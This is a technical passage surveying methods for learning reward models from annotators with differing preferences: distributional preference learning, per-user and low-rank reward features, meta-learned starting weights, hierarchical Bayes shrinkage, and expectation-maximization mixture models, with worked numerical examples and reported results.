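These results rule out a method that works for every population, but some assumptions make the average ranking recoverable. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) replaces the usual training loss with a binary classification loss, which focuses on which answer most people choose. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* describes the method's assumptions as a form of symmetry. If utility differences are spread symmetrically around their mean, the majority favours the answer with the higher mean utility. In simulations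 with artificial personas, the method reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%. The divided population violates symmetry badly, because a few people have much more at stake than the rest. Other assumptions, such as a small number of types, may make the types themselves identifiable, a problem that *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies.

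### Two answers from the same person

Suppose that each person answers the same question twice, with independent errors. In the divided population, both answers favour a with probability

0.2 σ(10)² + 0.8 σ(−1)² ≈ 0.258.

In the uniform population, the probability that a person chooses *a* both times is 0.415² ≈ 0.172. People with strong tastes repeat their choices, so the number of people who choose *a* twice reveals a minority that consistently wants it.

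Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by scoring each choice as +1 or −1 and defining τ as the variance, across people, of a person's average score. A pooled win rate of 0.415 is compatible with any τ from 0 to 0.97. But τ can be calculated from repeated choices linked to each person, because τ/2 equals the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person contradicts themself. Two different people disagree 48.6% of the time in both the divided and the uniform population. People contradict themselves 31.5% of the time in the divided population, which gives a τ of 0.34, and 48.6% of the time in the uniform one, which gives a τ of zero. Repeated answers don't reveal hidden ties, so the interface has to let people abstain to detect them.

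The errors must be independent. If people in the uniform population remembered their first answer and repeated it, both answers would favour option a in 41.5% of cases, and this repetition would look like firm disagreement between people.

Even with independent errors, two answers per person leave much about the population's utilities undetermined. The table adds a third population, in which half the people gain 0.88 from a and the other half lose 1.97.

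| Population | Mean gain from a | One answer favours a | Two answers favour a | Three answers favour a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% gain 10, 80% lose 1 | +1.2 | 0.415 | 0.258 | 0.216 |
| Everyone loses 0.34 | −0.34 | 0.415 | 0.172 | 0.072 |
| Half gain 0.88, half lose 1.97 | −0.54 | 0.415 | 0.258 | 0.178 |

Two answers per person can't distinguish the divided population from the third one, although their means have opposite signs. A third answer would distinguish them, but other populations would then match on all three answers. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* explains why. The probability of any pattern of d answers is a polynomial of degree at most d in a person's choice probability p, so the data determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ. Utility is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial, so these averages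 don't determine its mean. How many answers are enough depends on how close the means are.

### Estimating disagreement from paired labels

Shirali and colleagues use linked choices to correct direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly. Each data point is a pair of choices by the same person, possibly on different prompts. They train a network J to predict the probability that the person picks specified answers in both comparisons.

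They then give J the same comparison twice. Let J₁ be the predicted probability of choosing a both times, and J₂ the probability of choosing a and then b. Their sum is the average choice probability, and the variance of people's choice probabilities is J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)². To convert this into a variance of utility differences, they divide by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the mean difference Δ:

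V ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(Δ)².

To account for the curvature of the logistic function, the training loss replaces the predicted win rate σ(Δ) with σ(Δ) + ½σ″(Δ)V. Since Δ is unknown, the algorithm uses the difference implied by the policy it is training.

The approximation treats the curve as nearly straight over the range of people's utilities. If half the people gain 1 and the rest are indifferent, it gives a variance of 0.24, close to the true 0.25. For the divided population, the true variance is 19.4, but the approximation gives 2.7 even with the correct mean of 1.2. In a synthetic test with 40 possible answers and three types of user, ordinary direct preference optimization favoured answers in the middle, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average reward. The correction can help, but it is least accurate when a minority has a lot at stake.

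The method also requires J to make a difficult extrapolation. A dataset with few exact repetitions avoids the problem of memory, but J must then extrapolate from pairs of different questions to the same question asked twice.

With labels from every type of user, the mean gain becomes identifiable. A panel for the divided population would have one person from the minority and four from the majority. It would be unanimous in only about one in 190 comparisons, but its unanimous choices would favour a by about 403 to 1. The logarithm of these odds is 6, and dividing it by the number of panel members, five, gives the true mean gain of 1.2. Shirali and colleagues prove that this method works whenever every type follows the Bradley–Terry model. However, the estimate depends heavily on the model's predictions for very rare mistakes, because a panel unanimously favours b only when the minority member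 picks an answer that is worse for them by 10 units.

The method also wastes most of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree if it is to reliably find the best policy. As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results.

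### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which needs no annotator identities. It gives each answer a probability distribution over utilities instead of a single reward. The distribution is meant to show how the answer's utility varies with hidden context, their term for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input. This includes who is choosing, which criterion they apply and random errors. The spread can remain however much data there is, because it doesn't represent uncertainty from scarce data.

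In the mean-and-variance version, a network reads an answer a and produces a mean m(a) and a standard deviation s(a), which define a normal distribution. The model assumes that a comparison draws one utility for each answer, independently, and that the higher draw wins. The probability that a beats b is then

Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If a wins, the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. With means of 1 and 0, for example, a wins 92% of the time if both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% of the time if both are 2. A controversial answer thus has a flatter record, with win rates that depend less on how good its opponents are, and training can infer its spread from that pattern.

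The categorical version replaces the normal curve with probabilities qᵢ(a) on evenly spaced utility values, ten of them between 0 and 1 in the experiments. It can therefore represent an answer that some people love and others hate. The probability that a beats b is

Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ(a) qⱼ(b) wᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is 1 if value i is higher than value j, 1/2 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed choice. The researchers added a small bonus for spread-out distributions to stabilize training.

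To summarize a dataset, they compare the variation between answers with the spread within them:

r² = Var[m(a)] / (Var[m(a)] + E[spread(a)]),

where m(a) is the mean of the distribution for a, spread(a) is its variance, and both Var and E run over answers. A value near 1 means that the answers themselves account for almost all the variation in utility. A low value means that hidden context matters more.

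They tested the measure on the same helpfulness and harmlessness labels as before.

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions give the lowest r² to the combined data, so DPL detected the conflict without being given any information about it. An r² value can't be interpreted on its own, though, because 0.53 indicates conflicting criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other. Noise also lowers r², and GPT-3.5, which had relabeled half of the data, agreed with the human annotators only 63% of the time when it applied the same criterion.

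The spread is useful as a safeguard. On the prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the ordinary combined model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The DPL models did worse when the researchers compared mean utilities, at 30.5% for the mean-and-variance version and 32.1% for the categorical one. When they compared the first percentile of each distribution instead, the rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4%. This switch lowered accuracy in picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts from 68.4% to 66.4% for the mean-and-variance version and left it at 66.2% for the categorical one.

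The impossibility results still apply to DPL. It estimates the spread of each answer's utility by assuming that the utilities are drawn independently from a particular family of distributions, but the same person judges both answers. If a and b were the only answers, the mean-and-variance version would estimate a lower mean for a than for b in both the divided and the uniform population, because a loses most comparisons in each. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open under what conditions DPL recovers the true distribution of utilities.

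### Why a spread of utilities is not a utility function

Knowing the exact spread of utilities for every answer would not reveal any one person's utility function, because the spreads don't show which utilities belong to the same person. Suppose A and C are each worth 1 to half the people and 0 to the rest, while B is worth 0.4 to everyone. In a polarized population, half the people value A at 1 and C at 0, and the other half value A at 0 and C at 1. In an aligned population, half value both A and C at 1, and the other half value both at 0. Every answer has the same spread in both populations. If everyone chooses with the same consistency, each pair of answers also has the same pooled win rate in both populations, so DPL would receive the same data from both.

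If the two halves of each population are the principals, each with a disagreement point of zero, the Nash bargaining solution is very different in the two cases. In the polarized population, a coin toss between A and C gives the highest product of utilities, 0.25, as in the earlier example where both halves valued B at 0.4. In the aligned population, the same toss gives one half its maximum utility and the other zero, so the product is zero. The solution is instead a lottery that selects B five times out of six and A or C otherwise, with a product of about 0.17.

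Linked choices can separate these populations without any repeated question. Suppose each person compares A with B and C with B, and nobody makes mistakes. In the polarized population, nobody picks both A and C, while in the aligned population, half the people do. A ranking of all three answers would contain the same information, because it links three comparisons by one person. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that binary labels can be insufficient when subgroups differ in unobserved ways, which is a reason to collect ternary or otherwise richer feedback. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT ranked several answers at a time, so their raw data contained such links, but a pooled reward model does not use them.

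## A separate reward function for each annotator

When a dataset records who made each choice, a developer can fit a separate reward model to each person. This is the simplest individual reward model. Other people's tastes don't affect the result, but the developer has to estimate everything from one person's answers.

### One model per person

The choice between a pooled model and a separate one for each annotator is a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains however much data there is, and variance measures how much an estimate would change if the same person answered new questions.

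Suppose Ana repeatedly chooses between two answers, with a utility gap of 1 and a consistency of 1, so that she picks the better answer with probability p = 0.73. An estimate of the gap from n of her own choices has a variance of about 1/(n·p(1 − p)), or 5.1/n. A pooled model fitted to a large crowd has almost no variance, but it estimates the crowd's gap instead of Ana's. If the crowd's gap is 0.7, the pooled model's squared error is 0.09, and Ana's own model becomes more accurate after about 57 choices. If the crowd's gap is 0, the squared error is 1 and about six choices are enough, though the approximation is rough for so few choices. Separate models therefore become useful after fewer choices for people with unusual tastes.

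A real reward model has to estimate far more than one gap. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reward model trained on a single user needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy, about 25 times as many as a method that shares information between users. With 5 to 40 comparisons, training only the network's last layer worked best, but the models still predicted poorly. Few people will make 500 comparisons, and PRISM, a dataset that many studies of personalization use, has 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people, or about five each.

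### User embeddings

A developer can instead let everyone's choices shape most of the model and reserve a small part of it for each person. In P-RLHF, a method that Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) propose in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, the personal part is a user embedding, a vector that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. The embedding of user u is

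e_u = e₀ + o_u,

where e₀ is common to all users and o_u is a personal offset. The network reads e_u as if it were an extra word in front of the prompt and answer, so the same answer can get different rewards from different users. Someone who was absent from the training data gets e₀ alone.

The training loss is a weighted sum of two Bradley–Terry losses on the same choices. The first, weighted by α, uses each user's own embedding, and the second, weighted by 1 − α, uses e₀ instead. The second loss forces e₀ to predict people's choices reasonably well without any offset, which leaves less for the offsets to explain.

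Li and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using 23,292 comparisons from the ten most active workers in the dataset. With α = 1/2, the model predicted 61.7% of those workers' choices in new comparisons, compared with 60.3% for a pooled model. With α = 1 it predicted 58.6%, so the personal embeddings lowered accuracy unless the shared part constrained them. On workers who were not in the training data, the model scored 60.7% and the pooled model 59.2%. This gain is as large as the one for the ten known workers, but it can't reflect individual tastes because every new worker got the same embedding. Whatever caused it may also explain much of the improvement for the known workers.

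### Shared features and personal weights

The network in P-RLHF can use the embedding in any way at all, which makes it hard to say what a few choices reveal about a new person. In 2025 three groups independently proposed a more restrictive design. The reward that person h gets from answer y to prompt x is

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y) = Σₖ w_hk φₖ(x, y).

All annotators share the network that outputs the features φ₁, φ₂, …, but each annotator h has their own weights w_h. A feature might respond to an answer's length or formality. Training learns the features from the annotators' choices, so nobody has to name them.

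Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) call this a reward-feature model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) call their version LoRe, for low-rank reward modeling, in a paper of the same name. Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF. "Low-rank" refers to a table of rewards with a row for each person and a column for each possible answer. If every row is a mixture of the same few rows, the table has low rank, and a handful of entries in a new row can be enough to fill in the rest. Recommendation systems predict film ratings from sparse data in the same way. Language models can produce too many different answers to list in a table, so a network has to compute the shared rows.

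Training looks for the features and all the weights at once by minimizing

−Σ log σ(w_h · [φ(x, chosen answer) − φ(x, rejected answer)])

over all recorded choices. The difficulty is that features and weights multiply each other, so the loss has many local minima and the result can depend on the random starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues begin by arranging the choices in a table of users and answer pairs. A standard matrix method, the singular value decomposition, finds the few patterns that best reproduce this table, and training starts from those. They also penalize large weights. Without either step, results varied more from one training run to the next.

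The penalty is necessary partly because the features and weights are not unique. Someone with weights 3 and 1 on φ₁ and φ₂ has the same rewards as someone with weights 2 and 1 on φ₁ + φ₂ and φ₁ − φ₂. Unless the features have a fixed meaning, a developer therefore can't conclude from the weights 3 and 1 that the first person cares three times as much about one thing as about another. The reward differences are the same whichever of these equivalent descriptions training finds.

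Using the same features for everyone doesn't put their utilities in a common unit either, because the length of w_h depends on both how much someone cares and how carefully they choose.

### Fitting a new person's weights

For a new annotator, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights w. This is ordinary logistic regression, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum, and it has only as many unknowns as there are features.

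Suppose that there are two features, detail and warmth, and that a new user, Carla, answers eight questions. In four of them the answers differ only by one unit of detail, and she picks the more detailed answer three times. In the other four they differ only by one unit of warmth, and she picks the warmer answer once. The likelihood peaks where the predicted probabilities match these frequencies:

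w₁ = log(3/1) ≈ 1.10, w₂ = log(1/3) ≈ −1.10.

The model can now compare answers unlike any that Carla has seen. If one answer is two units more detailed and one unit warmer than another, the reward difference is 2(1.10) − 1.10 = 1.10, so the model predicts that she will pick the first answer 75% of the time. Because the two weights are equal in size, one extra unit of detail makes up for one unit of unwanted warmth.

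Eight choices are very little evidence, though. Each weight has a standard error of about 1.15, larger than the weight itself, and the predicted difference of 1.10 has a standard error of about 2.6.

A developer can learn more from each answer by choosing which questions to ask. PReF tracks which combinations of weights remain most uncertain and generates a pair of responses that differ in that direction. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way gave an accuracy that took more than 40 randomly chosen questions to match.

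Shenfeld and colleagues also tried the method on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. The features came from simulated users who each preferred two traits, such as concise and formal answers. Each volunteer made 15 choices that were used to fit their weights, and another 15 between a default GPT-4o answer and a version revised to suit those weights. Volunteers chose the revised answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This is encouraging, but the study didn't include answers revised to suit somebody else's weights, so some of the advantage may come from the revision itself.

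### Experiments with simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues simulated raters so that they could vary how many there were and how much they disagreed. They defined 13 measurable features of an answer, including its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user gives every feature a weight of +1 (like) or −1 (dislike), which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different users, and always picks the answer with the higher weighted total. Users like each feature with probability p, so they disagree most at p = 0.5 and become alike as p approaches 1.

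The researchers had such users label 60,829 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and trained a two-billion-parameter network on the labels and the users' identities, but not the 13 features. They then fitted weights for 500 new users and predicted those users' choices on 985 test pairs.

Accuracy rose with the number of raters in the training data, and Barreto and colleagues prove an error bound that also improves with more raters. The pooled model got worse as disagreement grew, while the reward-feature model with at least 32 features hardly changed. About 30 choices from a new user were enough for good predictions, and further choices added little.

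With ten choices from each new user, the reward-feature model predicted about 70% of their preferences. A more flexible network with personal inputs did poorly, probably because it had too much to learn from ten examples. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten examples in their prompts.

The most informative comparison is with a pooled model whose last layer the researchers retrained for each new user. This model is also a weighted sum of features, but it learned those features without using annotator identities. It did no better than the ordinary pooled model. A feature that half the population likes and half dislikes doesn't help predict pooled choices, so pooled training does nothing to preserve it. Developers who want individual utilities therefore have to use annotator identities from the start of training and can't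 just add personal weights to a finished pooled model.

These users suit the method unusually well, because they never make mistakes and their tastes are weighted sums of a few features. Each user also gives every feature a weight of the same size, so the experiment barely tests whether the model can recover how much more one feature matters to a user than another. In a second test, existing reward models served as the users, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for another dataset, PersonalLLM. The researchers held out one reward model at a time and fitted its weights from 50 choices. After they removed pairs on which at most two of the simulated users disagreed with the majority, the reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases.

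### Starting weights that adapt quickly

A few choices can change a new person's weights only slightly, so the starting weights matter. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) choose them by meta-learning, or training a model to be easy to adapt. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, uses the same weighted sum of shared features and repeats the following steps.

1. Take a small batch of users and divide each user's choices into a support set (10%) and a query set (90%).
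2. Starting from common weights w₀, adjust each user's weights by one gradient step on the support set: w_i = w₀ − η∇L_i(w₀), where L_i is the user's Bradley–Terry loss and η is the step size.
3. Measure how well the adjusted weights w_i predict the query set.
4. Change w₀ and the shared features so that these predictions improve.

Step 4 evaluates w₀ by how well it works after an adjustment, so the best w₀ may not be the one that predicts the average user most accurately. The method also gives users whom the model predicts badly more influence on w₀. It multiplies a user's query loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is the median loss in the batch and γ controls how sharply the factor rises.

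Cai and colleagues kept 1,287 PRISM users, trained on half and adapted to the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits. Meta Reward Modeling correctly predicted 65.3% of choices, against 64.4% for a pooled model. That result used a newer pretrained network to represent the answers. With the older network that most competing methods used, accuracy was 64.9%, so the gain on equal terms may be only half a point. The gain depended on meta-learning the starting point, since without it the same design reached 63.1% for new users, below the pooled model's 64.2%. Using more than two shared features brought no noticeable improvement.

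Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users was 37.9%, 2.0 points higher than without meta-learning. This score is partly due to chance, so its being below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the model had these users' preferences backwards. If the model were 65% accurate for everyone and each person had 15 test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43%. There is too little data to identify the users the model really misrepresents, whose utilities would need correcting in a bargain.

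### Shared and diverging directions of preference

A personalized model can beat a pooled one without learning anything about individuals, as the results of P-RLHF suggest. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, designed a model that makes the two sources of accuracy easy to separate. A frozen reward model turns each answer into a vector e(x, y) of 4,096 numbers, and a shared matrix V reduces this to a few features. User u's reward is

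r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u).

The vector Vw̄ is the population direction, the direction in which answers improve according to everyone's combined choices. Vδ_u is the user's deviation from it. Training penalizes the squared length of both, with a separate strength for each. Setting every δ_u to zero after training shows how much the deviations contributed.

The researchers applied the method to 200 users of Community Alignment, a large dataset of individually labelled preferences. The median user had made 225 choices, far more than anyone in PRISM. The full model was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the original reward model, which correctly predicted 64.0% of choices, but removing all the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The deviations still contributed nothing when the researchers removed the penalty, so the penalty wasn't the cause. They didn't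 help for users with more than 250 choices either.

Adapting to new users didn't improve predictions. For 60 users outside the training data, the population direction alone predicted 66.6% of choices. Adding a personal deviation fitted to five of each user's choices lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and fitting it to 50 choices gave 66.1%. Personal deviations gave no reliable gain on PRISM either.

Bose and colleagues had reported much better results for LoRe on PRISM, with 71.0% accuracy for new users against 61.0% for a pooled model. Eldagla and colleagues traced such figures to a fault in the released code. The code stored chosen answers as plain text and rejected answers as lists, so the rejected ones reached the model with brackets and quotation marks, and the model could identify the preferred answer from its punctuation. When they corrected this, accuracy in their own runs fell from about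 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. Bose and colleagues confirmed in correspondence that the fault had affected their published numbers. Cai and colleagues reran LoRe on PRISM and got 63.0%, below their pooled model.

A method may find no personal tastes because it cannot detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on planted tastes. They created 60 artificial users with opposing tastes. A single shared direction predicted 52% of these users' choices, while directions fitted to each user predicted 91%. They also added an artificial preference to the real PRISM data, with half the users on each side, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong differences with as little data as PRISM provides. It is worse at identifying individual users, since it matched only about half of even the artificial users to their own planted direction.

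Results on the artificial users also showed a weakness in LoRe, which requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. With a single feature, everyone therefore gets the same reward function, and LoRe's accuracy was 51%. The new method allows negative weights and reached 89% with one feature. LoRe needed a second feature, opposite in direction to the first, to do as well.

The population direction scores answers consistently but is hard to describe. When the researchers fitted it to two separate halves of the Community Alignment users, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores for answer pairs had a correlation of 0.92. The direction leans slightly towards answers that are confident, helpful and fluent, though these labels depend on which language model wrote the examples that define each concept.

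The null result may mean that people in these datasets mostly want the same things from a chatbot, and that their remaining disagreements are largely noise. A bargaining rule would then make little difference, because everyone's utility function would have the same maximum. But the features could also explain the result. The vectors e(x, y) came from a reward model trained on pooled choices, and Barreto and colleagues found that personal weights on such features don't help even when people differ sharply. The planted preferences don't show which explanation is right, because the researchers defined them as directions in the same vector space, which guaranteed that the method could represent them. A fair test of whether people mostly want the same things would require training the features themselves on choices labeled by annotator, with as many choices per person as Community Alignment has.

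### Hierarchical Bayes and mixed logit

Economists and marketing researchers have estimated personal weights from short questionnaires since the 1990s. They usually specify the features themselves, such as a credit card's fee and interest rate, and ask each person to choose between hypothetical products. Their model, called mixed logit, uses the same logistic formula for the choices and adds an explicit distribution of people's weights, typically a normal distribution g(w) with a mean μ and a covariance matrix that describes how the weights vary around it.

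If Δₜ is the difference in features between the option a person chose and the one they passed over in question t, the probability of the person's whole series of choices is

∫ [Πₜ σ(w · Δₜ)] g(w) dw.

The product is inside the integral because one person answers every question with the same w, which lets the model use the correlation between that person's choices. McFadden and Train (2000) prove in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that a mixed logit with suitable features and taste distribution can approximate any random-utility model as closely as one likes.

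Maximizing this probability over everyone's data gives the distribution of tastes but not yet anybody's own weights. Revelt and Train (2000), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, obtain those with Bayes' rule. They average w over the taste distribution, giving more weight to values that make the person's actual choices likely:

E[w | choices] = ∫ w L(w) g(w) dw / ∫ L(w) g(w) dw,

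where L(w) is the product in the previous formula.

Hierarchical Bayes estimates each person's weights together with the population's mean and covariance. Each round draws plausible weights for each person, given that person's choices and the current mean and covariance, and then draws a new mean and covariance given everyone's weights. After thousands of rounds, the average of a person's draws is the estimate of their weights, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain that estimate is. A single fitted w from a reward model does not include a measure of this uncertainty.

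Allenby and Ginter (1995) used this approach in *Using Extremes to Design Products and Segment Markets*. A bank had asked 946 people to make between 13 and 17 choices between pairs of credit cards, and the model estimated 14 weights for each person. Fitting each person's weights separately would not have worked with only about one choice per weight. In *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996) used product ratings instead of choices. After deleting some of each person's answers at random, they could still estimate individual weights, even when a person had fewer answers than weights.

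The personalized reward models use a simpler form of the same idea. Penalizing the squared distance between a person's weights and the population's is equivalent to assuming that tastes are normally distributed and reporting the most probable weights. A developer usually picks the strength of the penalty to maximize prediction accuracy, whereas hierarchical Bayes estimates from the data how much people vary. Meta Reward Modeling gets a similar effect without an explicit penalty, because one gradient step from w₀ can't move a user's weights far.

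### Shrinkage and its cost

All these methods pull a person's estimated weights towards the population mean, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose that in the population, the weights on detail and warmth each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Carla picked the warmer answer once in four questions, and her own data gave a weight of −1.10. With the population taken into account, the most probable weight w solves

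1 − 4σ(w) − (w − 1) = 0,

and the solution is w = 0. Carla rejected the warmer answer three times out of four, and the model reports that she doesn't mind either way. Her weight on detail, where her tastes are typical, only moves from 1.10 to 1.04. If she had answered 40 questions about warmth and picked the warmer answer in 10, her estimated weight would be −0.86.

When a person's own estimate is roughly normal with variance s² and tastes in the population have variance t², the combined estimate is

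[t² / (t² + s²)] × own estimate + [s² / (t² + s²)] × population mean.

With four questions about warmth, s² is about 1.33 and t² is 1, so Carla's own answers get 43% of the weight and the population gets 57%. (The formula gives 0.10 instead of 0 because her estimate isn't exactly normal.)

In the same example, shrinkage more than halves the mean squared error across the population, from 1.33 to 0.57. But someone at distance D from the population mean would be better represented by their own noisy answers than by the combined estimate if D² is greater than s² + 2t². Here that means anyone more than about 1.83 standard deviations from the mean, or 7% of the population.

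This shrinkage makes a chatbot that adapts to its user give slightly bland answers until the user has given more feedback. A bargaining rule, however, compensates people for what they concede, so if the model has moved Carla's weight on warmth to zero, the rule will treat warm answers as no concession from her. Reducing all her weights by the same factor would be harmless, because the result of Nash's rule doesn't depend on the units used for each person's utility. But shrinkage towards the mean changes the ratio between her weights and makes people look more alike than they are. In the example, the variance of the estimated weights is 0.43, compared with 1 for the true ones.

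People with unusual tastes who have given little feedback lose the most. Someone who has given none is represented in the bargain by the average person's utility function, which in effect adds a vote for the majority. With the model of Lenk and colleagues, a researcher can instead shrink each person's estimate towards the average of others of the same age or from the same country, but someone who is unusual within that group still has the same problem.

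The assumed shape of the taste distribution also affects the estimated weights. Suppose that half the population has a weight of 2 on warmth and the other half has a weight of −2. The mean is 0, though nobody has that weight. If someone picks the warmer answer in three of four comparisons, a model that assumes a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance estimates their weight at 0.84. A model that assumes the two groups instead gives a 98% probability that this person belongs to the first group, and estimates their weight at 1.93.

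## Models that sort people into types

The model in the last example was given the two groups' preferences, but a developer usually has to learn those from the choices too. Mixture models do this by learning a reward function for each type of annotator and giving each annotator the function of their type. Shirali and colleagues justify using types because there is rarely enough data to learn a separate reward function for everybody. A bargaining rule is also easier to apply to five types than to 50,000 individuals.

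### A mixture of Bradley–Terry models

A mixture has K reward functions r₁, …, r_K, one for each type, and K population shares s₁, …, s_K that add up to one. It assumes that each annotator belongs to a single unobserved type and follows the Bradley–Terry model with that type's reward function. For annotator i and type k, let

Lᵢₖ = Πⱼ σ(rₖ(chosen answer in question j) − rₖ(rejected answer in question j)).

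The probability of all the annotator's choices is Σₖ sₖLᵢₖ. This is the mixed logit formula with a sum over types in place of the integral over weights. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that annotator i belongs to type k:

mᵢₖ = sₖLᵢₖ / Σₗ sₗLᵢₗ.

Expectation-maximization (EM) estimates people's types and each type's reward function together. It starts from a guess, then alternates between using the reward functions to calculate type memberships and using the memberships to fit each reward function separately.

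### One round of expectation-maximization

Suppose Dana and Eli each answer three questions. Each question offers a warm answer and a cool one, and the two differ by the same amount every time. The current guess is that half the population is type 1, which picks the warm answer with probability 0.8 (a utility gap of 1.39), and half is type 2, which picks it with probability 0.3 (a gap of −0.85). Dana picks the warm answer twice and the cool one once.

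| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Dana's three choices | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 |
| Multiplied by the type's share | 0.064 | 0.0315 |
| Dana's membership probability | 0.670 | 0.330 |

Eli picks the cool answer all three times. The probability of this is 0.008 for type 1 and 0.343 for type 2, so his membership probabilities are 0.023 and 0.977. These calculations are the expectation step.

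The maximization step updates the types. Type 1's new share is the average membership, (0.670 + 0.023)/2 ≈ 0.35. Its reward function is refitted to everyone's choices, with each choice counted in proportion to the annotator's membership. In this example, that means a new probability of picking the warm answer:

(2 × 0.670 + 0 × 0.023) / (3 × 0.670 + 3 × 0.023) ≈ 0.64.

The same calculation for type 2 gives 0.17. In the next round, Dana's membership of type 1 rises to 77%. No round can lower the likelihood of the data, but the algorithm may settle on a solution that is better than nearby solutions without being the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

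The types' starting shares also affect each person's membership. If type 1 had started with a share of 30%, Dana's membership of it would have been 47%. Her choices are twice as likely under type 1, but type 2 would have been more probable overall because it was more common. With 12 choices in the same proportions, and still a 30% starting share, her membership of type 1 would have been 88%. Like shrinkage, a small starting share works against people with minority tastes who have given little feedback.

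### Assigning each annotator to one cluster

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose clustering because training a language model for every individual may be impractical. They first learn features that all annotators share and then look for the K reward functions that maximize

Σᵢ maxₖ log Lᵢₖ.

Each annotator counts only towards the type that fits them best, so Dana would belong entirely to type 1.

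Their error bound shows the trade-off in choosing K. One part grows with K times the number of features, divided by the number of choices per annotator. Another part measures how much annotators' choices differ from those of the rest of their cluster, and it falls as K increases. Recruiting more annotators doesn't reduce the first part, because the proof has to allow for every possible assignment of annotators to clusters.

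Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tested clustering with the same Reddit summaries as Li and colleagues. They trained an embedding for each of 21 workers, divided the workers into two groups by embedding similarity, and trained a reward model for each group. The two models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model.

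This is weak evidence for types. All three models are close to chance, whereas Li and colleagues' pooled model reached 60.3% on the ten most active workers. Shashidhar and colleagues don't report margins of error or the pooled model's accuracy for each group, so the groups may just contain more predictable workers. The similarities between workers may also be accidental. In a preliminary run with eight-dimensional embeddings, the highest similarity between two workers was 0.80 and the lowest was −0.88. Among 21 random vectors with eight dimensions, about two of the 210 pairs would, on average, have a similarity above 0.8 or below −0.8.

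### Mixtures of rewards and policies

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use EM to learn a reward function for each subgroup of the population, and then train one policy to maximize the reward of the worst-off subgroup. To show why a single reward function isn't enough, they prove that the pooled model's parameters differ from a subgroup's own by at least

ε(1 − s) / (4D),

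where s is the subgroup's share, D limits the size of the features, and ε measures how far the subgroup's choice probabilities stand out from those of the others. For the same ε, the minimum error for a subgroup with 10% of the population is nine times that for a subgroup with 90%.

Film reviews illustrate the problem. Suppose the majority wants positive reviews of any length, and the minority wants short reviews, whether positive or not. A short, positive review would suit both groups, but a language model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. The minority didn't get the short reviews it wanted, even though the majority would have been just as satisfied with them.

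In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) do without separate reward models. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with K copies of a language model, one for each type. It trains each copy on all the choices, weighted by each annotator's probability of belonging to that type. The reward for an answer is implicit in how much training has raised its probability. They set the starting memberships with a standard clustering algorithm and warn that EM is sensitive to these starting values.

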